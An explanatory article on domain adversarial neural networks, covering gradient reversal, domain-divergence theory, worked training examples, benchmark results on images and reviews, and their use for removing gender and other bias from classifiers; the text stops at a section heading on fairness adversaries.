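# Domain adversarial neural networks as a tool for removing bias

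## Bias, domains and learned features

A domain adversarial neural network (DANN) is a classifier that learns to describe its inputs in a way that gives no clue to where they came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed it for a common practical problem: labels cost money, and the labelled data a team can get often differ from the data on which its classifier has to work. A team may have labelled reviews of films, say, and need to sort reviews of books into favourable and unfavourable. Each of these collections is a *domain*, a set of data with its own distribution. The film reviews, which have labels, are the source domain, and the book reviews are the target domain. During training a second classifier, the *adversary*, predicts the domain of each example from the main network's internal description of it, while the training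 procedure adjusts that description so that the adversary fails. (This differs from training on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to fool a model.)

Researchers soon replaced the domain with other attributes. They have used the same adversarial training to remove personal characteristics from income predictions, tweets, generated dialogue and image recognition. Others have used it to make object recognition depend less on texture and action recognition less on the background scene, or to keep a patient's hospital, age or ethnicity from influencing a medical prediction. The results vary a good deal, partly because "bias" means different things in these cases.

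### How a network learns its features

A neural network classifier that estimates the probability that a photograph shows someone cooking can be divided into two parts. The *feature extractor* turns the pixels into a vector of features, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The *label predictor*, usually much smaller, turns those features into a probability. Nobody decides in advance what each feature represents. One may come to respond to steam, another to round metal objects, and many to patterns that have no name.

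Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the *loss*. Ganin and colleagues use the standard loss for classification, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gave to the correct label: L = −log p. If the photograph shows cooking and the network gives cooking a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives cooking a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30.

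The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number (parameter) in the network. A slope of 2 means that raising the parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.002. Each training step moves every parameter against its slope:

θ ← θ − μ · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is the parameter and μ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The slopes for the feature extractor come from working backwards from the loss through the label predictor, so the features drift towards whatever helps the label predictor. (A DANN adds the adversary's loss and flips the sign of its gradient on the way into the feature extractor.)

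An invented example shows how a network learns to treat the presence of a woman as evidence of cooking. Suppose that one feature is 1 when a photograph contains a woman and 0 otherwise, and that the label predictor multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to its score for "cooking". Women appear in 67 of 100 cooking photographs and 40 of 100 other photographs. At the start, the network gives every photograph a 0.5 probability of showing cooking. With the loss above, each cooking photograph of a woman then contributes −0.5 to the slope for that weight, and each of the other photographs of women contributes +0.5. The total is −13.5, so training increases the weight. It would increase the weight on a frying pan feature in the same way if frying pans were also more common in the cooking photographs.

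The figure of 67 is realistic. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Annotators recorded each person's gender as they perceived it, as either man or woman. A man was the cook in 33% of the cooking images used for training. In the trained model's predictions the share fell to 16%, so a ratio of two women to one man grew to about five to one. The same five researchers put the model's ratio at three to one in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), but on either figure the model exaggerated an existing imbalance. Image generators still tend to depict women as homemakers, and they exaggerate the gender imbalance of occupations relative to workforce statistics, according to *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*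 (2025).

### Two meanings of bias

One complaint about the cooking classifier is that it will stop working on photographs from, say, an army canteen where all the cooks are men, because the cue that helped in training will mislead it there. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a *shortcut* if it does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. Their examples include a network that recognises cows by the grass around them, and a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis reasonably well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

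The other complaint is that the classifier treats men and women differently. It more often misses men who cook than women who cook, which would be objectionable even if the classifier were never used on the canteen photographs. Gender is a *protected attribute* here, a personal characteristic on which a decision should not depend. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) also lists race, religion, disability and family status.

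A model can rely on a shortcut without being unfair to any group of people, or the reverse. The cow classifier's shortcut, for example, isn't unfair to anyone. A cooking classifier that relied on kitchen tiles would fail on images of campfire cooking, but it would fail equally for men and women.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of unequal treatment without a shortcut. It examined a skin-disease classifier that was considerably worse at detecting acne in older patients. Acne patients are much younger on average than the others, so age was the obvious candidate for a shortcut. The team trained many versions of the model, varying how much information about age their features contained. If age had been serving as a shortcut, the versions with less of this information should have been fairer,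 but the team found no significant relation (a rank correlation of −0.18, p = 0.07). The result was borderline, since on a chest X-ray task the same team took a correlation of −0.22 (p = 0.016) as a sign that a shortcut was present.

The two faults often occur together. Geirhos and colleagues say that some, but not all, problems of unfair algorithmic decisions are related to shortcuts, and they cite an Amazon hiring tool that learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing the applicants' names did not help, because the names of women's colleges revealed their gender. Hardt and colleagues call such substitutes redundant encodings. Because of these encodings, deleting the protected attribute from the data achieves little.

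Balancing the data does not reliably remove bias either. Suppose a dataset shows equally many men and women cooking, but children, whom nobody labelled, often appear in the cooking photographs. Across all the photographs, children appear more often with women. A classifier that treats children as a sign of cooking will then predict cooking too often for women, as Wang and colleagues point out. An adversary is attractive because it needs only gender labels, so nobody has to identify children as a source of bias beforehand.

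### Groups of people as domains

Photographs of men and photographs of women differ in their distributions of clothes, backgrounds and activities, so they are two domains in the same sense as film reviews and book reviews. A classifier that treats a woman's presence as evidence of cooking uses the domain to predict the label, as does a pneumonia detector that relies on recognising the hospital. In both cases, one might look for *invariant features*, which have the same distribution in every domain and so give the label predictor no information about the domain.

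*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) compares methods for coping with new domains with methods for fairness. It finds that many pairs equalise or optimise the same statistic, with the "domain" in one field corresponding to the "sensitive group" in the other. The methods are similar because early work on fair features borrowed its penalties from domain adaptation, the field to which the DANN belongs. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) states that previous work treated spurious correlations, fairness and distribution shift separately, although Creager and colleagues had compared them five years earlier.

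The analogy has limits. In the reviews problem, the target domain has no labels, and success means accuracy there. A team that wants to treat men and women equally usually has labels for both, but must decide what equal treatment means before it can measure success. Creager and colleagues also warn that much discrimination has sources other than errors on unfamiliar data, such as the choice of what to predict or the way people collected the data, and that a better algorithm may be unable to undo it. If annotators had labeled women at a stove "cooking" and men at a stove "working", invariant features would not correct the labels.

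### Probes and leakage

Researchers use a *probe* to test whether features still carry an attribute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure of running examples through a trained network, collecting the features, and training a new classifier to predict a property from them. The original network stays frozen. *Leakage* is how well the probe predicts a property that was meant to be removed. Wang and colleagues, who call their probe an attacker, apply the same idea to a model's predictions.

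Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what one could score without the features. Wang and colleagues train on 16,225 images of men and 6,601 of women from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. A probe that ignored its input and always answered "man" would be right 71% of the time on these images, so a leakage of 71% would not show that the features contain any information about gender. On their imSitu images, the same strategy would score 58%. Leakage should therefore be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

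There are several ways to build in a comparison with guessing. Wang and colleagues train and test their attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) balances five racial categories from health records and reports how far the probe's accuracy is from 0.2, the accuracy of guessing. Another option is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 even when the classes are imbalanced, and *Why2Speak* (2026) prefers AUROC to accuracy for that reason.

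The natural baseline for predicting a quantity such as age is to guess the average. Brown and colleagues trained networks to find disease in chest X-rays, froze them, and probed them for the patient's age. The probes were wrong by 11.3 to 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained on age from the start. The features therefore held some information about age, but far less than the images did.

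A low probe score may understate how much information about the attribute remains, because a better probe might have scored higher. Wang and colleagues therefore treat measured leakage as a lower bound. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note that nonlinear probes can readily recover an attribute from features where linear probes fail, and that a newly trained classifier may still recover it after adversarial training.

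High probe scores are also easy to over-interpret, because a probe can detect information that the rest of the network never uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Brown and colleagues compared X-ray models whose features revealed age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of patient age in models trained on data where age and disease were strongly correlated, and by 1.6% in those trained on balanced data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on balanced data leaked the attribute about as much as models trained on skewed data, but was far more accurate on the group it served worst. Leakage can show whether an attribute has been removed from the features, but finding out whether people are treated more equally as a result requires a separate measurement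 of the predictions.

### Two definitions of equal treatment

The simplest such measurement is *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in every group. If the classifier predicts "cooking" for half the photographs of women, it must do so for half the photographs of men. *Equalised odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an improvement, takes the true label into account. The classifier must predict "cooking" at the same rate for men and women both among photographs that show cooking (equal true positive rates) and among those that do not (equal false positive rates).

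These invented counts satisfy demographic parity and fail equalised odds:

| | Photographs of women | Photographs of men |
|---|---|---|
| Show cooking, classifier says "cooking" | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Do not show cooking, classifier says "cooking" | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| All photographs, classifier says "cooking" | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The classifier is right 90% of the time for women but does no better than chance for men, and demographic parity does not measure this difference. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about lending. A lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another and still satisfy parity, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one of the groups.

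*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) sets out how each definition corresponds to a kind of invariant feature. The label predictor uses only the features, so if their overall distribution is the same for men and women, the distribution of predictions is too, which satisfies demographic parity. If the features have the same distribution for men and women who are cooking, and also for men and women who are not, the predictions satisfy equalised odds. Training against an adversary that predicts the group from the features alone pushes towards the first condition, so even complete success guarantees only demographic parity. Where the groups have different base rates (the share of each that truly has the label), parity makes some errors unavoidable.

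## The original network: digits, street numbers and product reviews

Two groups developed the DANN in 2014 to help models learn across domains, not to make predictions fair. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), at Skoltech, near Moscow, worked on deep image classifiers and introduced the gradient reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), at two universities in Quebec, started from a theorem about learning across domains and tested the idea on a network with one hidden layer in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*. The groups then merged their work into the longer paper by Ganin and colleagues, which kept the Quebec group's theory, its product review experiments and its name for the network. Ajakan and colleagues did mention a 2013 method for "fair representations", which hide whether a person belongs to a given group, as a version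 of the same idea in another setting.

### Measuring the distance between two domains

Shai Ben-David and three co-workers had proved in 2006 that a classifier's error on a new domain has an upper limit, which depends partly on how different the two domains are. Their measure of the difference starts from a set H of classifiers that output 0 or 1. If η stands for one of these classifiers, the *H-divergence* between a source domain S and a target domain T is

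d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over η in H of | P_S[η(x) = 1] − P_T[η(x) = 1] |

If some classifier in H outputs 1 for 90% of film reviews and 10% of book reviews, the divergence is at least 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The divergence is 0 when every classifier in H outputs 1 equally often in both domains, and 2 when one of them separates the domains perfectly. Adding classifiers to H can raise the divergence but never lower it, since a new classifier may detect differences that the others miss.

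Searching H for the best classifier is usually impractical, so the *proxy distance* uses a classifier trained in the ordinary way. One trains a probe for the domain, which is a classifier that distinguishes source examples from target examples, measures its error rate ε on held-out examples, and rescales the result to 2(1 − 2ε). The distance is 2 if the classifier makes no errors, 1.6 if its error rate is 0.1, and 0 if its error rate is 0.5, which is what guessing achieves when the two domains have equally many examples.

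With high probability over the choice of training samples, the theorem guarantees for every classifier in H that

target error ≤ source error + d_H(S, T) + β + sampling terms

The sampling terms shrink as the samples grow and increase with the complexity of H. The remaining term, β, is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. For example, "unpredictable" can be praise in a film review and a complaint in a toaster review. A classifier that has to give the word one meaning will misjudge it in one of the two domains, however well it is trained, and β includes the resulting error.

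A DANN works on the source error and the divergence. It does nothing about β, and without target labels nobody can even measure β. That matters a good deal, as an extreme invented case shows. Suppose that the feature extractor puts favourable film reviews exactly where it puts unfavourable book reviews, and the reverse. If half the reviews in each domain are favourable, the two distributions of features coincide and the divergence is 0. The label predictor can be right about every film review, but it will then be wrong about every book review. The theorem still holds, because on these features any classifier's two error rates add up to 1, so β is 1. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, warn about this problem too: making two domains indistinguishable does not guarantee that bottles in one line up with bottles in the other. They used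 a few labelled target examples to keep the classes in place. (Later work proved that forcing features to be invariant can itself raise the error.)

The bound is a weak guarantee for a real system. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative whenever the divergence is 1 or more, which happens when a classifier can identify the domain with an error rate of 25% or less. The bound is more useful as a guide for training, which should keep the source error low and make the domains hard to distinguish.

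### The objective and its three updates

Ganin and colleagues turn the recipe into a single quantity. Write θ_f for the parameters of the feature extractor, θ_y for those of the label predictor and θ_d for those of the adversary. L_y is the loss on the label and L_d the same kind of loss on the domain. The objective is

E = mean L_y on source − λ · (mean L_d on source + mean L_d on target)

Only source examples contribute to the label loss, because only they have labels. Examples from both domains contribute to the domain loss, since everyone knows which collection an example came from. The feature extractor and the label predictor adjust their parameters to make E small, while the adversary adjusts its own to make E large, which means making its own loss small. Training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can improve by changing its own parameters alone. In practice each step draws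 some examples and makes three updates:

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The updates for θ_y and θ_d are ordinary training. Only the minus sign in front of λ in the update for θ_f is unusual. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would help the adversary, and the features would come to differ more between domains.

That minus sign is awkward for standard software, which computes the gradient of one total loss and moves every parameter in the direction that reduces it. The *gradient reversal layer* solves the problem with very little code. It sits between the feature extractor and the adversary and has no parameters of its own. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 (−λ in the 2014 version) on the way back to the feature extractor. Ganin and colleagues call the layer a "pseudo-function" with two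 incompatible definitions, because a real function that leaves its input unchanged has a slope of 1. The software doesn't check that the definitions agree, so ordinary gradient descent can carry out all three updates.

The theorem also requires the adversary to be at least as flexible as the label predictor, so that it can draw any distinction between features that the label predictor can. Otherwise the label predictor might depend on a difference between the domains that the adversary is too simple to detect. Ganin and Lempitsky use a stricter version, in which the adversary must also be able to represent any pattern of disagreement between two label predictors. They did not tune their adversaries, which had two or three layers, and they describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

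### One training step by hand

The smallest possible DANN has one feature, f = wx. With input x = 1 and parameter w = 0.5, f is 0.5. The label predictor multiplies f by 1 and the adversary multiplies it by 2, and each converts its score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The example has label 1 and comes from the source domain, which is also coded as 1. The learning rate is 0.1.

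The label predictor's score is 0.5, so it gives the correct label a probability of 0.622. The slope of its loss with respect to the score is 0.622 − 1 = −0.378. Since the label predictor's weight and x are both 1, the slope with respect to w is also −0.378. The adversary's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it gives the correct domain a probability of 0.731. The slope of its loss with respect to that score is −0.269, and the adversary's weight of 2 makes the slope with respect to w −0.538.

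Both losses would fall if w rose. The reversal makes the two gradients pull in opposite directions:

| Setting | Total slope for w | New w | Label probability | Domain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| Reversed, λ = 1 | −0.378 + 0.538 = 0.160 | 0.484 | 0.619 | 0.725 |
| Reversed, λ = 0.5 | −0.378 + 0.269 = −0.109 | 0.511 | 0.625 | 0.735 |
| Not reversed | −0.378 − 0.538 = −0.915 | 0.592 | 0.644 | 0.766 |

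(The probabilities in the lower three rows use the new w but the old weights of 1 and 2, and the sums use unrounded slopes.) With λ = 1, the adversary's gradient outweighs the label gradient, so w falls, the domain becomes harder to identify, and the label prediction gets slightly worse. With λ = 0.5, the label gradient is stronger, and the feature reveals a little more about the domain. So an adversary with a small λ may slow the growth of a domain-specific feature without removing it. Because the toy network has only one feature, it can't remove information about the domain without also losing information about the label. A real network has thousands of features, and the hope is that it can rely instead on those that predict the label in both domains.

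In the same step, the label predictor's weight rises from 1 to 1.019 and, if the adversary learns at full speed, its weight rises from 2 to 2.013. The adversary thus regains some of what it lost through the change in w, which is why the process takes many thousands of steps.

In the early steps the adversary has learned nothing and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore increase λ gradually with the schedule

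λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. They chose the 10 without tuning it. The later paper applies this schedule only to the feature extractor and keeps λ at 1 in the adversary's own update, so that the adversary learns as fast as the label predictor from the beginning.

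### A confidently wrong adversary

The reversed gradient rewards features for making the adversary wrong, which is not quite the same as removing information about the domain. Suppose the adversary gives the true domain a probability of 0.01 on every example. Its loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an adversary that gives each of the two domains a probability of 0.5. The feature extractor is trained to maximise this loss, so it is rewarded more for the first result. But swapping the first adversary's answers would identify the domain every time, so the features still contain all the information needed to identify it.

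The *confusion loss* of Tzeng and colleagues directly trains the features to make the adversary uncertain about the domain. It is the average of −log q over the domains, where q is the probability that the adversary gives to each. With two domains, it is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5. Training alternates between updating the adversary on the ordinary domain loss with the features fixed and updating the features on the confusion loss with the adversary fixed.

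Ganin and Lempitsky also describe a third option, borrowed from generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one produces artificial images and the other tries to detect them). It trains the features with the domain labels swapped, so the loss is lowest when the adversary is certain of the wrong domain. The table below compares the slopes of the three losses with respect to the adversary's score for the true domain. A positive slope means that training changes the features to lower that score.

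| Adversary's probability for the true domain | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The top row shows a practical weakness of gradient reversal, which is that the reversed gradient almost vanishes when the adversary is nearly perfect, just when the features most need to change. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that this can happen early in training, because the adversary learns quickly. In the bottom row, where the adversary is confidently wrong, gradient reversal still pushes in the same direction, and harder than in any other row, while the confusion loss pushes back towards 0.5.

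A well-trained adversary would not stay confidently wrong, since it could reduce its loss by reversing its answers, and at a true saddle point the problem disappears. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, object that training may never reach that point, and that if it stops short, the features that minimise the probability the adversary gives the true group are the ones that make it most confident in a wrong one. A subtler problem arises with three groups. If the true group is group 1, the adversary outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same loss, but the first reveals more. Their method trains the features to maximise the entropy, or uncertainty, of the adversary's whole output. It has the same optimum as the confusion loss, and the feature update does not need each example's group label, although the adversary's update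 still does.

Losses with better theory behind them have not consistently improved accuracy on the target domain. Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from swapping labels. In the 2017 comparison by Tzeng and colleagues, the confusion loss scored 0.791 and gradient reversal 0.771 when the network moved from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to USPS, a set from the US postal service. Gradient reversal did better in the opposite direction, by 0.730 to 0.665, and from house numbers to handwritten digits, by 0.739 to 0.681, though Tzeng and colleagues took the 0.739 from the earlier paper. Their own method beat both on all three tests, with 0.894, 0.901 and 0.760. It uses swapped labels, but it also freezes the features of the source images and trains a separate feature extractor for the target images, so the gain may not come from the loss. For removing bias, leakage is a more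 relevant test of these losses than accuracy on a target domain.

### Rotated moons and product reviews

The clearest demonstration of a DANN uses points on a plane. For the source domain, Ajakan and colleagues generated two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one for each label. The target domain was a new set of 300 unlabeled points from the same crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. They trained a network with 15 hidden units twice. An adversary learned to identify the domain in both runs, but its reversed gradient reached the hidden units in only one.

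The network classified the source points correctly without the reversed gradient, but got some of the rotated points wrong. Adding the reversed gradient let it classify every point in both domains correctly. This is because many hidden units in the plain network drew a line that also roughly separated the original crescents from the rotated ones, and the two most common such lines were gone in the DANN. The example is close to an ideal case for the theory, because a single boundary can still be right for both domains after a rotation of 35 degrees, so β can be 0, and the labels are equally common in each domain.

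The method worked much less well on product reviews. The data are Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. These four categories make twelve pairs of source and target. A review counts as favourable if it gave four or five stars. The input for each review is 5,000 numbers recording its words and two-word phrases. For each pair, Ganin and colleagues trained on 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews.

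The DANN was more accurate than the same network without an adversary on nine of the twelve pairs, equal on one and worse on two. Adding the adversary lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.4% on the books-to-DVDs pair and from 74.7% to 73.3% on books-to-electronics. The largest gain was on DVDs-to-electronics, from 73.2% to 75.4%. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the DANN scored 76.3% and the plain network 76.1%. Using a statistical test over the pairs, the paper reports a probability of 0.87 that the DANN is the better of the two. That may be right, but the test doesn't measure the size of the advantage, which averages 0.2 percentage points.

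A different method, the autoencoder, helped far more. An autoencoder is a network that learns features by reconstructing its input, in this case from a copy with half of the numbers deleted. Features learned this way from unlabelled reviews of both domains raised the plain network's average accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, and adding the adversary raised it to 81.3%. The autoencoder's features had a *larger* proxy distance than the raw word counts, meaning they made it easier to identify the kind of product, yet they transferred better. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theorem, but it does not, because the source error and β may have fallen by more than the distance rose. The result does show that a smaller distance between domains is neither necessary for better transfer nor a reliable sign of it.

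These experiments also raised the question of how to choose λ without target labels, which later became important. Ajakan and colleagues avoided it by using 100 labelled target reviews to select the settings. The merged paper uses reverse validation, which trains a classifier as usual and uses it to predict labels for the target reviews. It then trains a second classifier on the target reviews with these predicted labels and tests it on the source reviews, whose real labels are known. If the predictions were poor, the second classifier should do badly. For their image experiments, Ganin and Lempitsky suggest a simpler check, a low error on source labels together with a high error for the adversary, but the example of the swapped film and book reviews would pass it perfectly.

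### Digits, street numbers and road signs

The method became known for its image results. The experiments compared three networks: one trained only on the source domain, a DANN also trained on unlabelled target images, and one trained on labelled target images to estimate the best possible score.

| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
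| MNIST → MNIST-M | 0.5225 | 0.7666 | 0.9596 | 55.8% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 0.8674 | 0.9109 | 0.9220 | 79.7% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.5490 | 0.7385 | 0.9942 | 42.6% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 0.7900 | 0.8865 | 0.9980 | 46.4% |

MNIST-M consists of the MNIST digits blended into patches of colour photographs. People can still read them easily, but a network trained only on uniform strokes on a uniform background gets almost half of them wrong. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from street photographs, and the synthetic numbers are about 500,000 images the team generated from Windows fonts. The 55.8% in the first row is calculated from the accuracies as (0.7666 − 0.5225) / (0.9596 − 0.5225). The paper prints 52.9%, evidently by mistake, but its other three percentages agree with its accuracies.

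The experiment with synthetic numbers is closest to the situation where the method is most useful, because computer-generated images automatically come with labels and the real images have none. The DANN's accuracy was about one percentage point below that of a network trained on labeled real images. An older technique, which aligns the main directions of variation in the two sets of features, slightly reduced accuracy on the same task.

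The exact sizes of these gains are somewhat uncertain. For SVHN → MNIST, Ganin and Lempitsky reported an improvement from 0.5919 to 0.7107 in the 2014 paper, a gain of 12 points, but the gain in the merged paper is 19 points. Neither table includes a margin of error for the digit experiments.

The method failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained on MNIST alone classifies about 25% of the house numbers correctly, and the DANN did no better. The team's explanation is that SVHN is more varied, so a network trained on it learns features that also suit plain handwritten digits. Training on MNIST doesn't teach a network to handle clutter, colour or neighbouring digits. Plots of the MNIST network's features show the two domains far apart, whereas the SVHN network's features are much more mixed even before adaptation. An adversary can discourage features that differ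 between domains, but the label loss comes only from the source. If classifying the source images doesn't require a feature that works on the target, it is hard to see how the network would learn one.

Office, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office object, was the standard test at the time. Its domains are product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a good camera and photographs from a webcam. From Amazon to webcam, the DANN raised accuracy from 0.642 to 0.730, beating the best published result of 0.685. Between the two cameras, accuracy was already high, and it rose from 0.961 to 0.964 in one direction and from 0.978 to 0.992 in the other. Because the largest domain has only 2,817 images, the team started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. This *pre-training* accounts for much of the score. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation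 Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trained DANNs on Office without it, and their accuracy from Amazon to webcam was 0.164.

### DomainBed and the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

By 2020 researchers were publishing many new methods each year, often with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine of them under identical conditions. The task was *domain generalisation*, which is harder than the one the DANN was designed for. The network trains on several labelled domains and is then tested on a new one from which it has seen no images, not even unlabelled ones. The adversary therefore learns to identify which training domain an example came from, in the hope that features shared by all the training domains will also work on the new one.

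Their software, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images. For each method and each held-out domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is simply ordinary training on all the domains pooled together. These are the accuracies on unseen domains, in percent, when the settings are chosen on held-back data from the training domains:

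| Collection | What differs between domains | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | which photo collection | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| PACS | photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product picture or photo | 67.5 | 65.4 |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 | 48.4 |
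| DomainNet | six styles of picture | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 66.4 |

The DANN was ahead on two collections of photographs and behind on the three whose domains are styles of picture. No method, including the DANN, beat ordinary training (ERM) by more than one point on average. The main change from earlier work was a stronger baseline. With a larger network, stronger random distortion of the training images and careful tuning, ERM exceeded the best published results on four of the standard collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this does not refute earlier work, since the competing methods might also improve with the same care. They also did not test the DANN with unlabelled images from the target domain, so their results do not overturn its gains on digits.

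They also found that how they chose settings mattered as much as which method they used. When they selected settings by holding out one training domain at a time, ERM averaged 63.8% and the DANN 61.2%. On Rotated MNIST the DANN dropped from 97.9% to 89.1% (with a standard error of 5.5 points), while ERM stayed at 98.0%. Adversarial training is evidently easier to get wrong than ERM. They recommend regarding a method as incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

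Colored MNIST is the most instructive dataset for removing bias, because it contains a deliberate shortcut. Digits are red or green, and colour predicts the label well in two domains, but the relation is reversed in the third. All nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% when settings were chosen in the standard way. An adversary should struggle here because red and green are about equally common in every domain, and only their connection with the label changes. A feature that records only colour therefore has the same distribution in every domain, even though it is the shortcut to be removed. A variant of the DANN that compares the domains separately for each label can in principle detect the difference. That variant scored 62.0% and the ordinary DANN 58.3% when settings were chosen on the held-out domain itself, which real users cannot do.

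Later results are much the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that the DANN scored slightly higher than ERM on VLCS (78.6% against 77.5%) and lower on PACS (83.6% against 85.5%).

The PACS deficit comes mainly from sketches, where *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists 73.5% for the DANN and 79.3% for ERM. On paintings the DANN does better, with 86.4% to ERM's 84.7%. On DomainNet, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) gives the DANN 38.3% and ERM 44.0%. Some newer methods beat ERM. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best of them reaches 86.4% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ERM, although two methods that match feature distributions without an adversary score only 81.4% and 83.5%. Such gains can depend on the set-up. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation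 Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2 to 4 points with a frozen feature extractor, but when the whole network was trained and the photographs in PACS were held out, its method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. *FML-bench* (2026) includes improving on ERM on Colored MNIST as a task for AI research agents.

The DANN remains a standard baseline in domain adaptation, where unlabelled target data are available. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) describes it first in an overview of commonly used techniques. *EmoPhone* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for recognising people's emotional states from phones and wearable sensors. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) again studies sentiment in texts from different domains, but freezes a large pre-trained network and trains only a small adapter, a classifier and an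 adversary on top of it.

Pre-training has changed the problem more than any new adversary has. *PAS* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the best pre-trained networks outperform the best adaptation methods even without access to the target domain. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a simple linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, averages 98.6% on PACS, about 13 points above DomainBed's ERM. That may partly reflect the breadth of CLIP's training data, which leaves few styles of picture unfamiliar. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that current benchmarks may overestimate how well such models handle new domains, and warns that naively applying invariance methods to them can destroy much of what they learned in pre-training. Its method makes the features encode more information about the domain and separates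 that information from the part that predicts the class. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* likewise improved accuracy in most of its tests by giving the classifier information about the domain, which a DANN tries to remove.

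## Income prediction: when group and outcome are correlated

The adversary in a DANN can also be used with groups of people. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) replaced the domain with a protected attribute.

Their main test, like most of those below, used Adult, a collection of about 45,000 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to use a person's age, education, occupation and other details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute is gender, and about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than that. Gender and income are therefore correlated, whereas the background in the digit experiments revealed almost nothing about the digit. As a result, a network that removes every trace of gender from its features also loses some information about income.

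### The first fairness adversaries

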